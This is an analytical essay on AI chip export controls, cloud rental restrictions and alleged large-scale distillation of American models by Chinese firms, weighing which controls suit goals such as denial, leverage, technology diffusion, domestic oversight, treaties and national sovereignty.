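DeepSeek's R1, a model designed for reasoning, shows how much capability can pass this way. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares it with four models from Alibaba's Qwen family that developers trained on R1's answers. MATH consists of competition mathematics problems and GPQA of graduate-level science questions:

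| Model | Active parameters | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smaller models keep most of R1's mathematical ability but lose much more of its science.

Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens of R1's answers are enough to distill R1 into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Training the Qwen model on that much text once would take about 7.7 × 10^20 operations, or less than three days on a single server with eight H100s. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 itself took 4 × 10^24 operations, more than 5,000 times as many. This comparison understates the computing power behind the distilled model, because it leaves out the Qwen model's original training.

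When a developer publishes a model's parameters, or weights, anyone can download them for free and run or adapt the model without owning or renting the chips that trained it. Ansari notes that this adaptation, called fine-tuning, typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used in the original training. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* cites a Reuters report that research institutes linked to China's military had built an intelligence tool on Meta's open Llama model.

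A firm could download an open model, buy answers from a stronger one and use a few servers to train the open model on those answers. Neither hardware controls nor limits on renting chips would stop it, because the chips that produce the answers never leave the American developer's control. Supplier controls would have no effect on a model that already exists. Only the stronger model's developer can refuse to provide the answers, but customers can use false names and resellers to evade a refusal, as they can with compute providers.

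### What developers and governments alleged in 2026

American developers say Chinese firms are distilling their models on a very large scale. On 12 February 2026, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models and that Chinese firms were using resellers to get round its restrictions, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

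The White House promised in April to act against such campaigns, Lawfare reports. On 10 June Anthropic wrote to two senators that people linked to Alibaba's AI lab had generated another 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in about six weeks, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*.

By September, Anthropic had named seven Chinese firms. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July, and more than 23 million to Moonshot. It alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' questions to Claude and kept the answers for training. It also says MiniMax set up a shell company to resell access to American models, apparently to collect conversations.

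On 8 September three American security agencies endorsed the general charge that Chinese companies were distilling American AI models. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six firms and says they probably acted with the Chinese government's knowledge. It advises American developers to look for suspicious accounts, share their findings with each other and subtly alter the answers their models give to suspected copiers. Anthropic says it already blocks such accounts, asks some customers to prove their identity, and gives users a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text.

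China called the claims "unfounded accusations" and described distillation as a common industry technique, according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*. It also threatened "countermeasures" if the United States used the allegations to contain Chinese developers, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Critics add that American developers trained their models on other people's work without permission.

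The accounts agree on the main point, but most of the detailed evidence comes from companies that compete with the accused. The agencies' advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, although OpenAI did not release it until August 2025.

Even accurate counts of exchanges wouldn't show how much the Chinese models improved. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the gains "substantial" but said the company couldn't measure them precisely. He also said advanced chips still "very much matter", according to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*.

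The agencies go further, calling distillation the "critical core" of the firms' development. Epoch AI is more cautious, guessing that distillation can cut a rival's compute disadvantage several-fold but probably can't make up for having ten times less compute. The rival also needs compute for its own reinforcement learning, and the stronger developer can keep its best model private.

### Are chips a lasting chokepoint?

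*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (April 2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, argues that chips are not a permanent chokepoint. Smuggling makes chip controls hard to enforce, and developers can improve their models without the best hardware. Countries also compete on how widely they use AI, and for many purposes a small model is good enough.

Chatham House would keep export controls but add other measures. Governments could set compute thresholds for training, check who uses powerful systems through the cloud, and restrict who can run advanced models, on what scale and for which queries. A rival would then have to get round all these controls at once. Allies would need to coordinate, or a firm could look for the country with the weakest rules.

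Layers add less protection when the same trick can defeat all of them. Suppose each of three layers stops half of all attempts. If they fail independently, only one attempt in eight gets through. But if any attempt that passes one layer passes all three, as a well-documented shell company might, half still succeed. Chatham House's layers have this weakness to some extent, since a false identity can deceive both a compute provider and a model developer. Users of an open-weight model can avoid the restrictions on queries altogether by running it on their own machines. Efficiency gains also weaken Chatham House's proposed training thresholds, just as they weaken chip controls.

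DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, powerful chips that the original American rule allowed. This makes the company weaker evidence than it seems for Chatham House's point that DeepSeek innovated around hardware limits. If the distillation accusations are true, DeepSeek also benefited from the compute that American companies used to build their models.

More efficient methods also help the companies with the most compute. If one developer has 100,000 chips and another has 10,000, a method that doubles what every chip can do leaves the first with the same tenfold advantage. Gundlach and colleagues found that some of the most important methods work better at larger scale, so the gap may widen. Discovering such methods also takes a lot of compute, because developers have to run many experiments.

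Using data on 809 models, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of the best models' performance to the amount of compute. Training compute for the best models grew about 5,000-fold over the period they studied, while methods shared across the industry made compute only about 7.5 times more effective. However, their data end in March 2025, before most of the growth in reasoning models, and their main result rests on one test. A statistical breakdown of past models also can't rule out that a new method will change the pattern.

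Zhipu is one of the Chinese firms accused of distillation. Tang Jie, whom Epoch AI identifies as its head, has said that the gap between Chinese and American AI may be "actually widening". If he is right, distillation has not made up for the shortage of chips.

Efficiency gains do mean that withholding compute delays a given capability rather than preventing it. If a firm has only a fraction 1/g of the compute that a model requires, and shares fully in the industry's efficiency gains, it has to wait

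log g / log r years

A firm with a tenth of the leaders' compute would take about 2.1 years to match their current capability if the compute required fell threefold a year, and about seven months if it fell 60-fold. If distillation reduced the firm's shortfall from tenfold to threefold, the wait at the threefold rate would shrink to one year. But at the recent rate of growth, the leaders would increase their training compute fivefold in that year.

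## Which policy goals favour which kind of control

Chip controls can delay a rival, but whether the delay is worthwhile depends on what a government wants. Suppose the Malaysian company asks the United States for permission to rent 1,000 B200s to the firm in Shanghai. An American official who wants to deny China computing power would refuse. One who wants influence over Chinese developers might prefer the firm to rent in Texas, where American authorities could order its access cut off. An official who wants American technology used everywhere would probably allow the rental, and might also let the firm buy its own chips. Malaysia's government may be mainly concerned with whether the United States should make this decision.

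### Denying a rival computing power

Supporters of denial think computing power will decide who leads in AI. Feith (2026) called it "the decisive factor" in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee. By his figures, Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and the gap could reach 17 times by 2027.

The goal of preserving the American lead over China favours hardware control first, because the US Bureau of Industry and Security doesn't have to monitor a buyer that never gets the chips. It also favours controls on chipmaking tools, which slow the arrival of Chinese substitutes. But neither stops a Chinese firm from renting access to chips through the cloud. The *NDAA AI Export Controls Coalition Letter* (2026), organised by the American advocacy group FDD Action, lists remote access alongside smuggling, Chinese production and distillation as threats to the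 American lead.

The main argument for adding access controls, which Tan describes as the core rationale, is that it makes no sense to ban the sale of a chip while allowing the rental of its computing power. FDD Action makes the same case in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), which endorses the bill that would give BIS explicit power over rentals. The bill's Senate sponsors, the Republican Dave McCormick and the Democrat Ron Wyden, presented it as an extension of existing controls to the cloud (Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025)).

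Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, urged the Senate to pass the bill in a letter that Chris McGuire also signed. The letter cites Tencent's deal in Japan and the case of iFlytek, a Chinese AI company under American sanctions for human rights violations. The Financial Times had reported that iFlytek used banned Nvidia chips through cloud providers.

Consistency is a good argument for restricting chip rentals as well as sales if the danger comes from the models that Chinese firms train, since a model trained in Malaysia is as capable as one trained in Shanghai. The argument is weaker if the danger comes from physically having the chips, which Tan notes are still needed on site for autonomous weapons and split-second battlefield decisions. A government worried only about those uses could consistently ban sales and allow rentals.

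A government that wants to treat chip sales and cloud rentals consistently could restrict both or allow both. BIS has approved the sale of 75,000 H200s to Alibaba. Their combined TPP is about 99 times the amount that Chinese firms can rent from a foreign data centre before its supplier needs a licence. An official who approves that sale needs a reason other than the amount of computing power to refuse a much smaller rental.

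Supporters of denial also have to decide which Chinese firms to refuse. The letter to the Senate cites a CSET study of thousands of AI contracts from China's military, in which nearly three quarters of the suppliers were civilian companies with no state ownership ties. If that pattern holds generally, a list of known military companies will miss most of the military's suppliers. This supports BIS's November 2026 approach, which covers every company headquartered in China. But the study doesn't show that most Chinese AI companies work for the military, so such a rule will also block many that don't.

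Brookings' *The tension between AI export control and U.S. AI innovation* (2024) makes two objections to extending controls to the cloud. The first is that the targeted firms would still try to rent computing power through chains of intermediaries. The second is that American universities could suffer, because export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Brookings cites figures showing that more than 70 percent of full-time graduate students in electrical engineering and computing are foreign.

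The concern about universities applies mainly to broad controls on AI technology. The November rule covers companies based in arms-embargoed countries that use data centres abroad, so it wouldn't affect an Indian student in California. The Remote Access Security Act could affect that student if BIS used its new power broadly enough.

### Keeping leverage over a rival, and sight of it

Some analysts who worry about China would let Chinese firms rent American chips but not buy them. In August 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia would pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from selling H20 chips to China. RAND's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025) argued that this deal gave up leverage for little in return. If American cloud companies rented out the chips instead, they could end a customer's access whenever circumstances changed. Nvidia would still sell its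 chips, and the cloud companies would earn rent on them.

AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) supports renting computing power from data centres in the United States or closely allied countries, an idea it credits to Egan and Heim.

If policy changes, a government can cut off access to rented chips but not to chips already sold. Suppose BIS lets a Chinese firm buy 20,000 H200s every three months, then ends the sales after a year. The firm keeps 80,000 working chips. If it had rented the same chips in Texas, it would keep the models it had trained but lose the computing power.

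RAND adds that every renewal of a rental contract gives the United States a chance to negotiate, whereas a buyer replaces its chips only every three to four years. But customers on the long contracts common in Southeast Asia would negotiate less often than if they had bought chips. The leverage in such contracts comes from the power to end them early, which a foreign provider may not want to use against a large customer.

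The United States could also use sales as leverage. Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested selling H200s in limited numbers and bargaining over each shipment, much as the Trump administration had done with AI sales to the Middle East. This would raise Nvidia's market share in China while preserving America's overall lead. But once a chip has arrived, it gives the United States no further leverage unless the buyer needs support or spare parts.

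If Chinese developers rent computing power from American companies, intelligence agencies may also be able to see what the developers are doing. According to Tan, providers generally say they don't monitor customers' work, but they are technically able to. Even basic records could show that a Chinese developer had suddenly tripled its use of computing power. Tan considers the value of this intelligence an open question, which outsiders have little chance of answering.

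The leverage and intelligence arguments are weaker in practice because Chinese firms have mostly avoided the American data centres where Washington could most easily watch them and cut them off. Renting out chips instead of selling them therefore works best when customers have no alternative. The November 2026 rule limits their alternatives by restricting large rentals abroad but not in the United States, though Chinese firms might still use Chinese chips rather than accept American surveillance.

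People who want leverage disagree about whether to use access controls or save them. Tan describes two strategies. Washington could block rentals, which would leave Chinese firms with fewer alternatives and make US licences for chip sales more valuable in negotiations. Or Congress could give BIS the power to block rentals, which BIS could hold in reserve as a threat. A supporter of denial and a supporter of leverage can therefore both vote for the Remote Access Security Act, even if the first wants BIS to block rentals and the second wants it to hold back.

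Countries targeted by export controls can retaliate. When the United States extended its controls to majority-owned Chinese subsidiaries in 2025, China imposed sweeping restrictions on rare earths, though Tan notes that American tariffs also played a part. The two governments then suspended their measures for a year. China could impose such restrictions again, since it makes 93 percent of the world's supply of a type of magnet that American weapons manufacturers need.

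### What CSET and CNAS argued in 2023

Some research centres that supported other chip controls once opposed broad limits on cloud computing. In May 2023, CSET's *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud*, which the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) also posted on its website, advised against restricting cloud services for everyone in China, calling such a control infeasible and possibly harmful. It also warned that Chinese firms might turn to foreign clouds more often if their own chips fell far behind.

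After BIS tightened its chip rules that October, CSET advised the agency in more detail against barring American cloud providers from serving Chinese customers. BIS had already restricted chip shipments to Chinese companies' own data centres abroad, which CSET considered the most worrying route. CSET thought few Chinese firms were likely to rent from American providers while the gap in computing performance remained small. It also expected a ban to send customers to foreign providers, speed up China's efforts to make its own chips, and leave the United States knowing less about Chinese AI.

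The argument about small numbers is weaker now, because the gap in chip performance has grown and companies as large as Tencent and ByteDance have arranged to rent Blackwell chips by the thousand. But they did so mostly through foreign providers, and CSET's advice concerned American ones. CSET could therefore accept the November 2026 rule without contradicting what it wrote in 2023, though it isn't clear whether it would.

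There are clearer signs that views shifted at CNAS. *The Cloud Can Solve America's AI Problems* (2023), a Foreign Policy article that CNAS listed in October 2023, criticised the chip controls themselves. It called them too blunt, because they stopped harmless commercial buyers, and too leaky, because anyone they stopped could smuggle chips or legally use the cloud.

*Closing the Remote Access Loop*, a piece in Issues in Science and Technology that CNAS listed in June 2026, treats legal cloud access as a gap to close. It calls for mandatory customer checks and welcomes the progress of the Remote Access Security Act. It argues that what providers already know about their customers cannot replace a requirement to verify and report that information (Issues in Science and Technology (2026)).

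CNAS now publishes arguments for regulating the cloud, whereas in 2023 it published a warning against restricting it. This is a smaller change than it may seem. Customer checks don't have to lead to a ban on Chinese customers, and CNAS also carried the RAND article that recommended renting computing power to China. Authors at a think tank don't have to agree with each other.

### Spreading American technology

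Another group wants American companies to sell as widely as possible. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, has said that "Winning the AI race = market share", according to AI Frontiers. David Sacks, who chairs a council of science advisers to the president, warned that Chinese companies were exporting Huawei chips together with DeepSeek's models. He argued that the United States would lose large parts of the world if it didn't make its own technology just as easy to buy.

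Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that a ban pushes Chinese companies to develop better chips of their own. Jensen Huang made the same argument while he ran Nvidia. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that defended sales of the H20, adds that governments shouldn't punish companies for designing products that comply with the rules.

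This goal favours few limits on hardware and light checks on renting. Influence would come from suppliers, because foreign developers would depend on American companies for chips, software and updates. The most important software is CUDA, a platform Nvidia has developed for nearly two decades for programming its chips. A developer that has written all its code for CUDA has a good reason to keep buying Nvidia's chips.

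In the near term, Chinese chips pose little threat to sales outside China. AI Frontiers cites an estimate that Huawei would make 805,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025, too few to meet demand in China, and reported in December that Huawei wasn't yet exporting them. Huawei itself doesn't plan to have a chip that can compete with the H200 until late 2027. The Washington Examiner reports that DeepSeek delayed a model because of persistent technical problems training it on Chinese chips.

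Sacks's concern is better supported if it is about models. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, offers foreign governments its models packaged with hardware that they can keep on their own premises and that need not be Chinese. CSET names Malaysia, Singapore and Kenya among the countries that can host AI this way.

Selling chips abroad also doesn't mean that people there will use American models. Chinese developers used American hardware to train 100 of the 103 models that AI Frontiers counted for 2024. Alibaba's Qwen overtook Meta's Llama as the most popular family of open models in September 2025, and many Western companies run open Chinese models on American chips.

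Supporters of wide sales often compare AI with 5G networks, where Huawei did very well abroad. AI Frontiers points out that a country that buys Huawei's 5G equipment must also use Huawei's software, whereas an Nvidia chip can run anyone's model. Dean Ball, the main staff author of President Trump's 2025 order on promoting AI exports, has acknowledged this problem, warning that America could help pay for data centres abroad that end up running Chinese models. He suggested that American developers help build these data centres and run their own services in them.

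Just Security's *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* doubts that buyers will remain dependent on the chips. Anthropic once trained its models on Nvidia chips but has moved most of its work to Amazon's and Google's, and Google trains Gemini on its own chips. So a good engineering team can leave Nvidia's CUDA software. But Anthropic and Google had other excellent American chips to move to. A Chinese developer would have to move to worse ones, so it may stay with Nvidia for longer.

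The Chinese government's policy is the strongest evidence against the market-share argument for China. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, reports that Beijing told data-centre operators to get more than half of their chips from Chinese producers. Officials also reportedly told AI developers to run finished models on Chinese chips, while considering whether to allow them H200s for advanced research. In May 2026, four months after Washington allowed H200 sales to China, The Washington Times reported testimony from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that none had been completed.

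If these reports are right, Beijing wants American chips for work that domestic ones do badly and reserves the rest of the market for Chinese suppliers. American sales would then help Chinese developers without taking much business from Huawei. China's effort to make its own chips also predates the American controls. According to the Washington Examiner, China has spent more than $150 billion on it since 2014, and BIS didn't restrict AI chips until 2022. The controls may still have made Beijing more determined, as Brookings argues.

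Some analysts would allow chip sales to China but base the limits on what China can already make. The Washington Examiner's *China hawks urge caution as Bessent floats sales of top Nvidia chips* quotes Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank. He would compare a chip with Huawei's best rather than Nvidia's newest, and refuse to sell it if it were far ahead.

*The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026), published by AI Frontiers, aims to protect America's lead in total computing power. It proposes tying the quality of exported chips to Chinese performance and keeping the American advantage at a fixed, favourable level. Quantity matters too. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s, which have about the same total TPP as 880,000 of the newer B200s. Protecting the American lead would therefore require a cap on total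 chip exports, which the January 2026 rule doesn't set.

### Overseeing developers at home

A government that wants its own developers to build safe AI has little reason to deny them chips. It can require compute providers to report large customers, or it can regulate the developers directly.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) concludes that compute governance "simply is not suitable" as a general system for domestic oversight. Ball thinks export controls on chips have worked reasonably well, despite serious flaws. But he argues that governments have used compute mainly to limit or deny a rival's capabilities, and that doing this to their own economy would be senseless.

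Ball argues that if a government tried to stop misuse at the level of the chip, the chip would have to inspect the work it was doing, so every AI data centre would contain a government-mandated security weakness. He cites Chinese hackers who broke into American phone networks partly through wiretapping systems required by law. Some users would also move to hardware without the inspection feature, which could create an underground market.

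Ball also rejects rules that apply to any model above a threshold. Developers update their models almost weekly, and thresholds designed before reasoning models appeared would have missed some of the most advanced models. He would instead regulate the company, so that oversight could cover its research practices, its security and all its models, including those it uses only internally. Under his proposal, the government would authorise private bodies to certify developers that volunteer. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models.

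Another option is to punish only harmful uses of AI. Ball objects that if someone used an AI system to commit 10,000 frauds in a day, the police would have to investigate each one, while the developer would have little duty to prevent them.

The case for regulating developers is strong because they are in the best position to test a model's capabilities or let others test them. CSET told BIS that monitoring would involve three decisions: whether someone is training a large model, whether that model might have dangerous capabilities, and what to do about it. A compute provider can help with the first, but judging a model's capabilities requires testing it.

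However, Ball's argument is much weaker against the limited reporting that Egan and Heim proposed, which doesn't require anyone to inspect what a chip is computing. Such reporting would also fill a gap in his plan. No certifier would watch a developer that didn't join a voluntary scheme, but its provider would still know that it had rented 48,000 H100s for two months. The provider's report would let an official ask what the developer was training.

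A company like Google is its own provider, so the government has to regulate it directly as a developer or send someone to check its machines. Ball does support one domestic measure aimed at data centres, which is faster building permits for operators that meet strict security standards.

### Reaching an international limit on AI

Hardware control matters most to people who want governments to agree on a limit to AI development. Each government would need evidence that its rival had not trained a forbidden model, so Ansari's three-stage treaty plan relies on physical inspection, as do most of the methods in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

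Records from compute providers can't supply that evidence by themselves. Suppose a country declares 100,000 H100s and hides another 20,000. Even if every log from the declared chips is accurate, the hidden ones could perform about 10^26 operations in roughly five months at 40 percent utilisation, so the rival has to look for the chips themselves.

Counting only the chips within a country's borders would also miss those its companies rent abroad. If the Institute for Progress's projection for the end of 2026 is right, inspectors who counted only the chips in China would miss a quarter of its AI computing capacity. An agreement between two countries would therefore also need provider records to show who was using the chips in third countries.

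Denial can make this goal harder to reach. Smuggled chips are the most likely to be missing from an official register, and their owners have good reason to hide them. If export controls also speed up the growth of a separate Chinese chip industry, inspectors will need access to Chinese factories as well as Taiwanese ones. But China might have more reason to negotiate if an agreement gave it access to chips it couldn't otherwise buy.

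### Independence for countries that import chips

The United States has about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power and China about 15 percent, according to CSET, which leaves about 10 percent for all other countries. Many of their governments want what they call *sovereign AI*, which usually means control over their own data, infrastructure and models. For them, who owns a data centre and who supplies its chips matter more than where it is located.

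CSET finds that most countries end up with what it calls partial sovereignty. India develops models for its own languages but relies on Nvidia and AMD for chips and on American companies for much of its cloud computing. Singapore uses both American and Chinese technology and has built language models for Southeast Asia. France has gone further towards independence. Its leading developer, Mistral, is building large data centres in Europe, though with Nvidia as its partner. In November 2025 President Macron called for European companies to get preference in public contracts.

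Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026), in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, warn that governments remain dependent on the technology companies that now sell them "sovereign" data centres and models. They compare these deals with twentieth-century oil concessions in the Middle East, which gave foreign companies exclusive rights over land and a great deal of power over the countries that owned it.

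Yew and colleagues acknowledge that the oil was already in the ground, whereas AI companies bring the resource with them. This probably makes chip importers weaker than the oil producers were. A government that nationalised an oilfield still had the oil, but one that seized a data centre would have chips that grew more outdated every year and no one to sell it replacements.

Owning a data centre isn't enough on its own to control who uses it. Under the November 2026 rule, a Malaysian company may own its building and every server in it and still have to ask BIS before it takes on a large Chinese customer.

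A country that wants independence should care most about control through suppliers. It can buy from more than one supplier, insist on contracts that guarantee updates, and use chips and software that make switching easier. These measures take time and money. CSET notes that countries behind the leaders may prefer to adopt AI quickly, even if that leaves them dependent. American officials who want to spread US technology are counting on them to do so.

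### Disputes over values and disputes over facts

Some of these disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same evidence. A rule that slows China's military AI also holds back harmless Chinese research, and people can reasonably differ on how much of that is acceptable. They can also disagree about whether the US government should decide whom a Malaysian company serves, or how much privacy customers should give up to help catch a few who lie.

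But many opponents in the American debate share the same goal. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, a discussion of the H20 decision, one speaker observed that both sides want the United States to be stronger than China in AI. They disagree about whether restricting compute or making China dependent on American technology would better achieve this. The dispute is largely about facts, three of which matter most.

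Denying China American chips will gain much less time if Chinese chips catch up in two years than if they take ten. The market-share argument for selling chips depends on how long American sales postpone that date. Suppose Huawei would match the H200 in late 2027 without American sales and in late 2028 with them. The sales would prolong China's dependence by a year, but Chinese developers would have the use of every chip sold in the meantime. Nobody has measured this delay. Beijing's purchasing rules suggest that it is small, because they guarantee Chinese suppliers a market whatever Nvidia sells.

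Renting out computing power loses most of its advantage over selling chips if providers can't reliably identify their users, since the United States can't threaten to cut off a customer it doesn't know about. An intermediary can hide even a customer as large as Tencent. But a customer of that size still has to negotiate contracts with people who probably know whom they are dealing with, so a legal duty to ask could make a real difference. Hardware controls have the same problem to a lesser degree, because smugglers also use shell companies.

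**Does a control work only once?** Tan describes an argument that Washington should save restrictions on cloud access for an emergency, because Chinese firms will prepare to live without that access once it is restricted. There is some evidence for this, since Beijing kept discouraging purchases of American chips even after Washington lifted its brief restriction on the H20.

Buyers can also come back. Nvidia had lost the Chinese market for AI chips by late 2025 but won some of it back in 2026, after the US and Chinese governments had allowed some sales. Chinese buyers still lacked a good alternative, and they might be less willing to return once they have one. A control probably becomes less effective each time a government uses it, and this happens faster as substitutes improve. BIS has now restricted large rentals abroad, so the argument for waiting applies mainly to Chinese firms that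 rent inside the United States.

The goals and controls fit together as follows:

| Goal | Control of hardware | Control of access | Control through suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny a rival computing power | Main tool: refuse sales and pursue smugglers | Block large rentals, which would otherwise replace sales | Restrict chipmaking tools and memory to slow substitutes |
| Keep leverage over a rival and sight of it | Sell few chips or none, so that the rival has to rent | Main tool: rent, keep records and cut off access if necessary | Slow substitutes, so that the threat of a cut-off still matters |
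| Spread American technology | Few limits on sales | Light checks on customers | Main tool: rely on buyers' dependence on American chips and software |
| Oversee developers at home | Little use, apart from security standards for data centres | Provider reports, as a check on direct regulation of developers | Little use |
| Reach an international limit on AI | Main tool: count chips and inspect data centres | Provider records, to show who uses chips in other countries | Factory records, to keep track of new chips |
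| Make an importing country independent | Own the chips and keep them at home | Set national rules for local providers | Main concern: avoid relying on one supplier or one foreign government |
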